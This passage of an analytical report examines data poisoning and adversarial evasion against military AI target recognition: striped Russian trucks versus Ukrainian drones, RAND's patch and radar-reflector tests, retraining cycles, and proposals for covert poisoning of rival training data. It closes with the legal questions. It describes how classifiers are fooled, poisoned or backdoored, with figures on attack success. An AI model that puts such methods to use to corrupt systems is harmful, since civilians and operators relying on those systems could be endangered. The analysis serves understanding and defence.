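It is unclear whether the paint saved any trucks. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media that the paint would not stop Ukraine from burning them. Ukrainian officers have a reason to dismiss a Russian countermeasure, but a pro-war Russian channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) also doubted that the paint would affect current drones. Newdick notes that stripes may make little difference to an infrared camera.

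In September a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, mostly with AI guidance. Ukraine evidently still found the guidance worth using after the stripes appeared. But the figure does not include a hit rate or show how many targets were striped trucks.

Retraining on the striped trucks could create a new weakness. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Russia could then repaint its trucks plain and put stripes on wrecks, as in the earlier example of red stars painted on tanks. A model that relied on stripes could also endanger civilian drivers on the same roads if someone painted stripes on their trucks. This would be clean-label poisoning if Russia had planned it, but nothing suggests that it did. Developers could reduce the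 risk by keeping plenty of plain trucks in the dataset.

### RAND's 2022 tests of hiding from AI

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, imagined an army trying to hide a valuable vehicle from an opponent that used AI to search camera, radar and radio data. They tested evasion attacks on models with sound training data and left decoys for later work. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects were less dangerous to the US military than academic papers implied, because such attacks were hard to mount outside a laboratory.

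In one experiment, researchers designed patches with colourful patterns to confuse detection models. When they added the patches digitally to images, detection fell almost to zero for all three models tested. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that fooling a distant surveillance aircraft might take patches at least as large as football fields.

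They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99 percent of video frames would still leave a moving vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds on average. The calculation probably overstates how hard it is to hide, because successive frames are nearly identical. A model fooled by one frame will often be fooled by the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

Secrecy gave the model limited protection in a separate test on CIFAR-10. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 percent. These attacks altered the image files directly, which someone painting a truck cannot do. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones, according to CSIS, and this should make it harder for Russian engineers to test a paint scheme on a captured model.

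The radar experiment is more relevant to retraining. Zhang and colleagues simulated placing a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that produces a bright spot in a radar image, at the centre of each vehicle. The model's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 percent. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, the score rose to 56. That is almost a full recovery, but from a single known trick that they could simulate in any quantity. A force has to identify an unfamiliar countermeasure before it can simulate it and retrain.

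Another proposal is to keep spare models ready, each trained on a separate part of the data, so that a force could replace a compromised model at once. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, models trained on a three-way split of the data were 10 to 12 percent accurate under attack, compared with 18 percent for a model trained on all of it. Against poisoning, a spare would help only if its share of the data was clean, so dividing the data by source would make more sense than dividing it at random.

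### How quickly forces have updated their models

Drawing on the electronic warfare of the Second World War, Zhang and colleagues estimated how long each step of a response would take. In that war, each side had to notice that the other had defeated its radar, withdraw the equipment and field something new. The wartime evidence published since those estimates covers only some of the steps.

| Step | RAND's 2022 estimate | Evidence from Ukraine |
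|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Highly variable | Striped trucks soon appeared in public photographs; no figures for subtler changes |
| Develop a fix | Days to weeks | About a week to collect recordings of a new type of drone |
| Send out new software | Hours | Remote updates for acoustic stations; no published time for drones |
| Train personnel | Weeks | From 30 minutes to a day to learn a drone with autonomous features |

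The one-week figure in the table comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when Russia introduces a new type, the team needs about a week to gather enough recordings to train the model, then upgrades every station remotely. This fits RAND's estimate of days to weeks. But Zvook's developers knew what the new weapon was and only had to add a class for it, without having to work out which of their old recordings were false.

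Public sources are much vaguer about how often image classifiers are retrained. The ministry describes its data as continuously updated but does not give the interval between new versions of a model. CSIS reports that engineers retrain frequently to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it does not give an interval either. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to Russian camouflage and declined to give specifics. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) includes an interview with an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, who said of navigation, control systems and radio frequencies that "in three months everything can change". Because the remark was not about classifiers, it is a poor guide to how often they need retraining.

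Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work for only a short time. Retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and start the cycle again. If Russia repainted its trucks every 30 days, and Ukraine took three days to notice, seven to collect and label images, and four to retrain, test and install the model, the model would be out of date for 14 days of every 30. Noticing the change two days sooner would save more time than cutting installation from a day to an hour.

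Ukraine could shorten the cycle by adding stripes to existing pictures or 3D models of trucks instead of waiting for new footage, much as RAND did with its reflectors. Varying the patterns at random might also prepare a model for schemes that Russia has not yet tried. Russia would also need time to repaint thousands of trucks, and many would still have the old colours until it finished.

Staged decoys would probably take much longer to notice than stripes. Anyone who sees a photograph of a striped truck knows that Russia has changed something, but a good decoy looks like what analysts expect. In laboratory tests, retraining on clean data can largely restore ordinary accuracy, but a force will not start collecting that data until it suspects a problem.

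### What slows a correction

A force first has to confirm what it hit. The ministry reports that Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, checking them all would take 550 hours a day, or about 70 eight-hour shifts. Much of the work would be easy, because video often shows a vehicle burning or its ammunition exploding. A collapsing inflatable is also easy to identify. Checking is harder when smoke hides the target or the drone's video ends on impact, and a force in a hurry may then accept the operator's word.

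Drone operators may have a personal interest in whether a destroyed target is recorded as real or as a decoy. Russia began systematically collecting drone video, strike results and the performance of individual pilots in 2025, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The records include personal identifiers and provide labelled data for training AI. A pilot with a strike record to protect has a reason to report a destroyed decoy as a destroyed gun, though CSIS does not report that pilots do this.

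Moving the footage is another obstacle. Ukrainian sources send Delta tens of terabytes of data a day, and jamming regularly interrupts the links that carry drone video. Sending 10 terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about nine days, so units near the front have to choose what to send.

The choice affects what the next model learns. Delta's video service uses AI to give priority to streams that show fighting or large equipment movements, and less to flights over fields that look empty. This makes good use of analysts' time, but a hidden launcher is more likely to be in a field that looks empty. As in the calculation where analysts labelled only what the model had flagged, retraining on the busy streams would leave out many of the targets hardest for the model to detect. The team partly makes up for this by applying slower analysis to blurred and high-altitude footage.

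Developers have to test the retrained model before releasing it. The Avengers team keeps a separate test set that shares no content with the training data and includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is a good safeguard against a model that has only memorised its training images, but developers have to update the test set as the war changes. They need striped trucks in it to tell whether retraining solved the problem, and confirmed decoys to measure how often the model mistakes decoys for real targets.

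There are also many models to test. The Avengers team and outside developers prefer small models, each suited to a particular camera or height, because they are more accurate on their own task and quicker to retrain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use against enemy targets. A correction to the shared dataset reaches each of these systems only after its developer trains and tests a new version.

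Finally, a weapon may fly with an old model after a better one is ready. Ukrainian companies put recognition software on a small computer inside the drone so that it can find a target when jamming cuts the link to its operator. Unlike Zvook's stations, such a drone may sit in a crate until launch. Ukraine has not published how long drones wait between their last software update and launch. If the wait were 30 days, and 10,000 Hornets in three months means about 110 a day, some 3,300 drones would be carrying models of different ages at any time. Units also modify their own drones, the Azov officer told Altman, so a new model might not work on all of them without further adjustment.

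An operator can make up for some of this. The Azov officer said that the drones can find and attack a target by themselves but that the corps leaves the decision to a person. An operator who sees a striped truck will recognise it at once, provided the drone still has a working link and has not already flown past.

### AI targeting in the 2026 conflict with Iran

Reports that a force used AI to choose targets in the 2026 conflict with Iran do not by themselves show whether either side's deceptions poisoned a model. If a missile hit a decoy, for example, the decoy might have fooled a classifier trained on clean data, a human analyst or a crew working from old coordinates. Showing that poisoning was responsible would require the training images and evidence that removing the false ones corrected the error. Measuring how well live updates worked would require error rates on independently confirmed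 targets from before and after an update.

Commanders' statements usually give much less detail. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, credited AI models with helping to rescue a downed F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines in April, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026). The account does not name the country or explain what the models did. Bradley also warned that hostile AI agents could alter information in American databases unnoticed, but he presented this as a future threat.

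## How analysts and lawyers compare intrusion with deception

Intrusion gives an opponent more control over a classifier's mistakes than staging false scenes does, but staging is harder to uncover by inspecting the data and usually easier to defend in law. Analysts and lawyers often call both "data poisoning", although an argument about one may not hold for the other.

### Where the two routes differ

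The table compares an intruder who reaches the dataset itself with an army that arranges what the other side's sensors and spies observe.

| Point of comparison | Cyber-injected poisoning | Deception-driven poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A login, an agent or a compromised supplier | Control of what the victim observes |
| Knowledge of the model | Very useful, and an intruder may be able to steal it | Usually none, but the deceiver must know when and how the victim collects |
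| Precision | Single images or labels | Whole scenes, with an uncertain effect on the model |
| Share of data affected | Usually small, to avoid notice | Small overall, but possibly most of a rare class |
| Who labels the false examples | Often the attacker | The victim |
| Do provenance checks help? | Often | Rarely, though they can show reliance on one site or source |
| Cost | From a cheap web domain to years of running an agent | Decoys, crews and time, repeated for years |
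| Deniability | Good until someone traces the intrusion | Good, because armies hold exercises anyway |
| Confirming success | Possible with continued access | Mostly guesswork until war |

Staging decoys takes longer than inserting files. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 genuine launcher images and an opponent wants false ones to make up 40 percent of the class, which takes 667 of them. An intruder could add the files in one session. An army that kept five decoys in the open, while the other side used one satellite pass in three for training, would need about 400 passes, or more than a year at one a day. It would also have to move the decoys from time to time, because hundreds of near-identical pictures of one field would add little to the training and might make an analyst suspicious. But 667 unexplained files added by an intruder in one day would stand out in an edit history.

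A deceiver who cannot see the model has to rely on tricks that would probably fool people as well. This may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. RAND concluded in a 2022 study of evasion that ordinary ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective than patterns designed against a particular model.

Intrusion and deception also differ in what the opponent has to keep secret. An intruder must hide the act, because an altered label file in a classified store has no innocent explanation. An army can set up a decoy battery in full view and call it a training exercise, so it only has to hide the purpose.

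Success is much harder for a deceiver to confirm than for an intruder. An intruder with continued access might read the developers' test results or run the finished model. An army that stages scenes in peacetime gets almost no feedback. Even a missile strike on a decoy in wartime would not prove that the poisoning had worked.

An opponent can combine intrusion with deception by sending a spy to read the dataset without changing it. The spy could report which sites and angles the other side collects, and the opponent could arrange its decoys to match. There would be no altered files to discover. Britain's deception about the V-1 flying bombs similarly benefited from decoded German messages.

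### The argument for covert American poisoning

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Conti proposes that the United States corrupt Chinese and Russian training data in peacetime, so that their reconnaissance and targeting systems work badly when a war begins. Conti prefers human agents to hacking because an agent inside a laboratory could poison a model gradually and tailor the false data to it. The victim would need far more resources to find and repair the damage than the attacker needed to cause it. Even the suspicion of poisoning might help the United States, since commanders who distrusted their software would return to slower human analysis.

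Conti cites no operation that worked this way and no test of how much it would reduce the accuracy of the victim's model. As evidence that the idea is not hypothetical, the article cites China's large supply of AI specialists and the more than 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students in the United States who stay after graduating. American agencies could meet many Chinese researchers this way, but those who stay in the United States do not work in Chinese military laboratories. The few who return would matter more, and China's security services have strong reason to watch them.

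Conti concedes that recruiting an engineer on the other side would be the hardest and riskiest method, but considers poisoning by an agent nearly impossible to attribute. That seems too confident, because an agent has a name, an employer and a login history, and may confess if caught.

The United States could also lose more from retaliation than it gained. Conti considers American forces particularly vulnerable because they use so much open-source, commercial and foreign data. He recommends developing defences and offensive tools together, since China and Russia are already working on such attacks. This argument is persuasive only if American restraint would not change what those countries do, and Conti offers no evidence on that point.

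The benefit of making an enemy distrust its software is uncertain too. In the 2024 figures for Maven, human analysts were considerably more accurate than the software. A force that went back to analysts would lose speed but might make fewer mistakes.

### Poisoning without a break-in

Hershkovitz is more concerned with the public datasets and models that military developers download. The memorandum calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability because an opponent can influence a classified model without entering a classified network. One corrupted public model could reach several agencies at once. Unlike propaganda, which has to persuade its readers, poisoned data can affect an official who never sees it, through a search result or a threat assessment. Analysts reviewing the output may miss the error if they have learned from the same corrupted sources as the software.

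This argument about exposure is good, but it does not show how large the effect on a target classifier would be. Hershkovitz describes poisoning as no longer hypothetical and cites four cases. Researchers carried out two of them as demonstrations, altering web-scale datasets and data for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and all four concern civilian systems. The memorandum also relies partly on Conti for its claims about military target recognition, so the two works are not independent evidence.

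Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and to rehearse decisions in which the AI's output is plausible but wrong. The advice is sound even if poisoning is rare, because bad weather and new camouflage also make classifiers unreliable. Ginsberg complains in Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's money still goes to tools for spotting fake images, video and audio, while research on corrupted models has not reached its budgets.

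### Why RAND expects AI to help the side that hides

A RAND report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), advises the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. It would also deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. Past deceptions often depended on talented amateurs, but software could plan them continuously. A 2019 War on the Rocks article had suggested that deception might prove to be AI's "killer app".

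RAND argues in part that combining reports from many sensors into one consistent picture is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But a commander does not need a perfect answer to every case, and approximate methods may be good enough unless the hiding side can keep producing difficult cases. RAND makes a stronger point when it observes that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected.

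The forecast is mainly about evasion during a battle, but the same decoys could also poison a training set. An army with good decoys therefore has to decide when to show them. If it displays them in peacetime, they may enter its opponent's training set, but the opponent gets years to learn how they differ from the real equipment. If it stores them until war, they keep their surprise but do not poison the model its opponent trains in peacetime.

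### What Chinese military writers propose

Chinese military writers place tampered data and faked vehicle signatures in the same category. Peter Singer and Tye Graham summarise these writings in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). An article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, divides the enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Operations against data include inserting corrupted examples and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to radar, cameras and heat sensors. Some would also imitate another vehicle's engine vibration. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among methods of attack.

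Singer and Graham also describe an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert. The Red commander set out decoy guns and imitated troop signatures. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at them, which gave away the positions of Blue's guns, and Blue lost more than half of its fire units. Nothing in the account suggests that Blue's software had trained on such decoys, so this was evasion. The explanation came from the winning commander, who had an incentive to tell a good story.

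The writings show what China's military wants its officers to think about, but not whether it could corrupt an American training set. They are stronger evidence that it expects others to try to deceive it. In August 2023 a Chinese drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in training so that pilots would practise telling them apart. PLA Daily has warned commanders against relying too much on AI, and recent guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data.

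China's buying plans suggest which kinds of deception might work against it. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew on more than 9,000 public requests from the Chinese military for AI-related products. They found requests for software that combines pictures from military, civilian and foreign-owned satellites to identify military equipment. An army could stage scenes for all of those satellites without entering a Chinese network. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which would leave a contractor little time or money to check whether a photographed launcher was real.

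Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception, based on the Chinese military's procurement requests. Those requests show what the military wanted to buy in 2023 and 2024, not what it received or how well it worked. The dataset also leaves out classified contracts, where the most important targeting models would probably appear.

### Harm to civilian data

Armed forces increasingly analyse the same data as everyone else. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that this makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian users. They note that Iran reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. An opponent who wanted to mislead those models would have to corrupt a product that civilians also use.

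Most large vessels broadcast their position, course and speed so that other ships can avoid them. Several of the Chinese requests were for ways to learn normal traffic patterns from these broadcasts, which would make unusual movements easier to spot. If a navy broadcast false positions to corrupt those patterns, merchant crews would receive them too.

The danger depends on both how and where the false data enters. An intruder who alters a popular public model could harm thousands of civilian systems, while altering one label file in a classified store may harm none. A decoy launcher made of plywood and photographed by a commercial satellite would hardly affect software that maps crops. False data in a system that forecasts electricity demand could leave a grid short of power, and Hershkovitz points out that operators might mistake the errors for ordinary drift.

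*Mind the Gap* (2024) concludes that it may be necessary to separate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. Separation would protect military systems from faults in public data and give opponents less reason to corrupt that data. But many military developers would find it slow and expensive to do without public models.

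Deception aimed at a targeting model could also make a crisis worse. Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests for software that would predict political tensions from news, social media and business data. If the United States staged a false build-up to mislead Chinese target recognition, such software might classify it as preparation for an attack. The researchers recommend both investing in deception and talking with China about these systems. Each would make the other harder, since China would have little reason to trust assurances from a government that was feeding Chinese software false signals.

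### American law on covert action

Conti argues that data poisoning fits the US legal definition of covert action, which covers efforts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the government's role. The president must approve such an operation in a document called a finding, and the government must notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead, with technical help from the Defense Department. Conti compares this arrangement with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

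Conti would also apply three principles from the law of war as policy, although they do not bind a government in peacetime. Distinction would confine the poison to military systems. Proportionality would require planners to limit triggers to clearly military situations, so that a corrupted model did not fail around civilians. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage, which Conti describes only as a higher chance of misidentification. These limits suit an agent who can choose individual images, but they would be hard to guarantee for a public dataset, where the attacker does not know who will use the model.

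An army that sets up decoys on its own training ground probably wouldn't need a presidential finding, because the covert-action statute excludes traditional military activities. It is less clear whether giving a forged manual to a foreign spy would require one, especially if an intelligence agency runs the operation. An operation that has a finding, or doesn't need one, could still violate international law.

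### Poisoning in peacetime under international law

The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen treat data poisoning as cyber sabotage. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they suggest that corrupting the datasets China uses for AI research could, in the right circumstances, slow its progress without using force. Their chapter *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023) examines such operations under the rules on the use of force and on intervention in another state's affairs.

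Intervention is unlawful when one state coerces another over matters the other is entitled to decide. Secretly lowering a classifier's accuracy does not obviously coerce the victim, which still makes its own choices, unaware that anything is wrong, but it arguably deprives the victim of control over its own defences. Governments also disagree about whether entering a foreign network breaches sovereignty. Britain has said that no separate rule against violating sovereignty exists for cyber operations, while France regards a foreign state's cyberattack on its systems as a breach. An army that stages scenes on its own land avoids that dispute because it enters neither foreign territory nor a foreign computer.

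Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that peacetime poisoning falls into a legal gap. International humanitarian law applies only once an armed conflict exists. If an agent corrupts a targeting model in peacetime and the model causes civilian deaths in a war three years later, the deaths do not bring the agent's earlier act under humanitarian law. Human rights law might cover some cases, but White thinks its focus on individuals and limited reach abroad leave much of this conduct unregulated.

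Governments have long carried out sabotage in peacetime, such as contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel. White considers poisoning different because the harm appears much later, may spread to civilian systems through shared datasets and may be impossible to remove completely. White reports that Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, also concluded that data poisoning falls into a legal gap. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) argue more broadly that American legal doctrine needs updating for fast, intense wars in which forces combine cyber operations with other targeting.

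White hopes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a principle dating from 1899 under which people remain protected by humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. Applying it to poisoning would mean asking whether civilian harm was foreseeable, how essential the affected system was and whether anyone could undo the damage. White acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, the clause applies only in armed conflict, like the rest of humanitarian law. White also concedes that a wider reading would not supply precise rules or identify who poisoned the data.

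Peacetime law lacks a specific rule protecting civilians from a weapon that someone corrupts before the war starts, but other rules limit what an army can do. The rules that Corn and Jensen examine already apply in peacetime. The First Geneva Convention also restricts use of the red cross emblem in peace as well as war, so an army could not lawfully paint it on launchers for foreign satellites to photograph. White discusses poisoning as a cyber operation, but the concern about foreseeable harm would apply equally to an army that staged scenes to make the enemy mistake buses for launchers.

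### Ruses, perfidy and attacks in wartime

Staging has explicit legal support in wartime. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The rule does not require the deceived observer to be a person. False entries in an enemy's military database could also count as misinformation, so staging probably has a smaller legal advantage over intrusion in war than in peace.

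The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying their trust in legal protection, for example by pretending to be a civilian in order to attack. Armies must not misuse protected emblems either. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that such misuse undermines trust in the whole legal system. Painting red crosses on launchers would be unlawful regardless of how it affected the enemy's model. The model might learn to ignore any vehicle with a red cross, or to treat real ambulances as launchers.

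The rule against perfidy is harder to apply to an intruder who relabels pictures of launchers as civilian trucks. Soldiers can still recognize the launchers, and only the software misclassifies them as civilian vehicles. Lawyers have not settled whether misleading a program counts as inviting an enemy's trust. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wrote in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) that few people had explored how techniques against AI interact with the rules on perfidy and precautions.

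Whether poisoning is itself an attack also matters, because attackers have legal duties towards civilians. The 1977 treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. White reasons that poisoning during a war may count as an attack if the people responsible could reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm is delayed.

On that reasoning, it matters which mistake the poison produces. In the worked example with trucks and launchers, decoys with exaggerated signatures reduced false alarms on trucks, and decoys with weak signatures increased them. If the trucks were civilian, exaggerated decoys would protect their drivers as well as the launchers, while weak ones would expose more drivers to attack. An army that chose weak decoys to make the enemy waste missiles could foresee the danger to the drivers.

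A decoy can also endanger people without affecting any model's training. If an army sets up a plywood launcher beside a village, an enemy missile may hit the launcher as intended and still kill villagers. The decoy is a lawful ruse, but the army's duty to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks counts against placing it there.

### Who answers for misidentified civilians

Suppose a drone with a poisoned classifier destroys a bus it has identified as a launcher. Responsibility for the deaths falls first on the force that sent the drone, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that faulty AI recommendations can lead to misidentified targets even when a person formally remains in control. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds has done little to verify the target.

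States also have a duty to review new weapons for legality before using them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines who must review weapons with AI and what the reviews must cover. Live updating complicates these reviews, because a review of the peacetime model would not cover a version retrained the night before a strike. A force could repeat the most important checks after each update, though this would delay corrections.

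A commander may have broken no rule if they had no reason to suspect the training data. That defence weakens as warnings accumulate. If a force follows Hershkovitz's advice and assumes that some of its data is poisoned, its commanders cannot easily claim surprise when a classifier makes a strange mistake. Conti expects some governments may knowingly keep using a corrupted system if it still destroys targets. Those governments would be in a much worse legal position than a force that had been deceived.

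The opponent who poisoned the data may share the responsibility. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik considers whether the user of an AI system or the opponent who tampers with it should bear an attacker's duties, and proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. Under such a test, an army that only made its launchers harder to find would usually not be an attacker. An army that taught the enemy's model to identify buses as launchers might be one, whether it altered the data using a stolen password or staged repainted buses, so staging would lose much of its legal advantage over intrusion.

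Kwik has proposed an answer, but lawyers are still working on the question. According to Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Kwik has received funding for a larger project on how international law governs defences against military AI.

Proof would be difficult under any rule. Investigators would need the training data, the version of the model the drone carried, and evidence of who had altered or staged the images. A force that had bombed a bus would have a reason to blame foreign poisoning instead of its own carelessness. Conti anticipates that an adversary might shift the blame to the United States in this way, and a government that did run a secret poisoning programme would struggle to disprove a false accusation.
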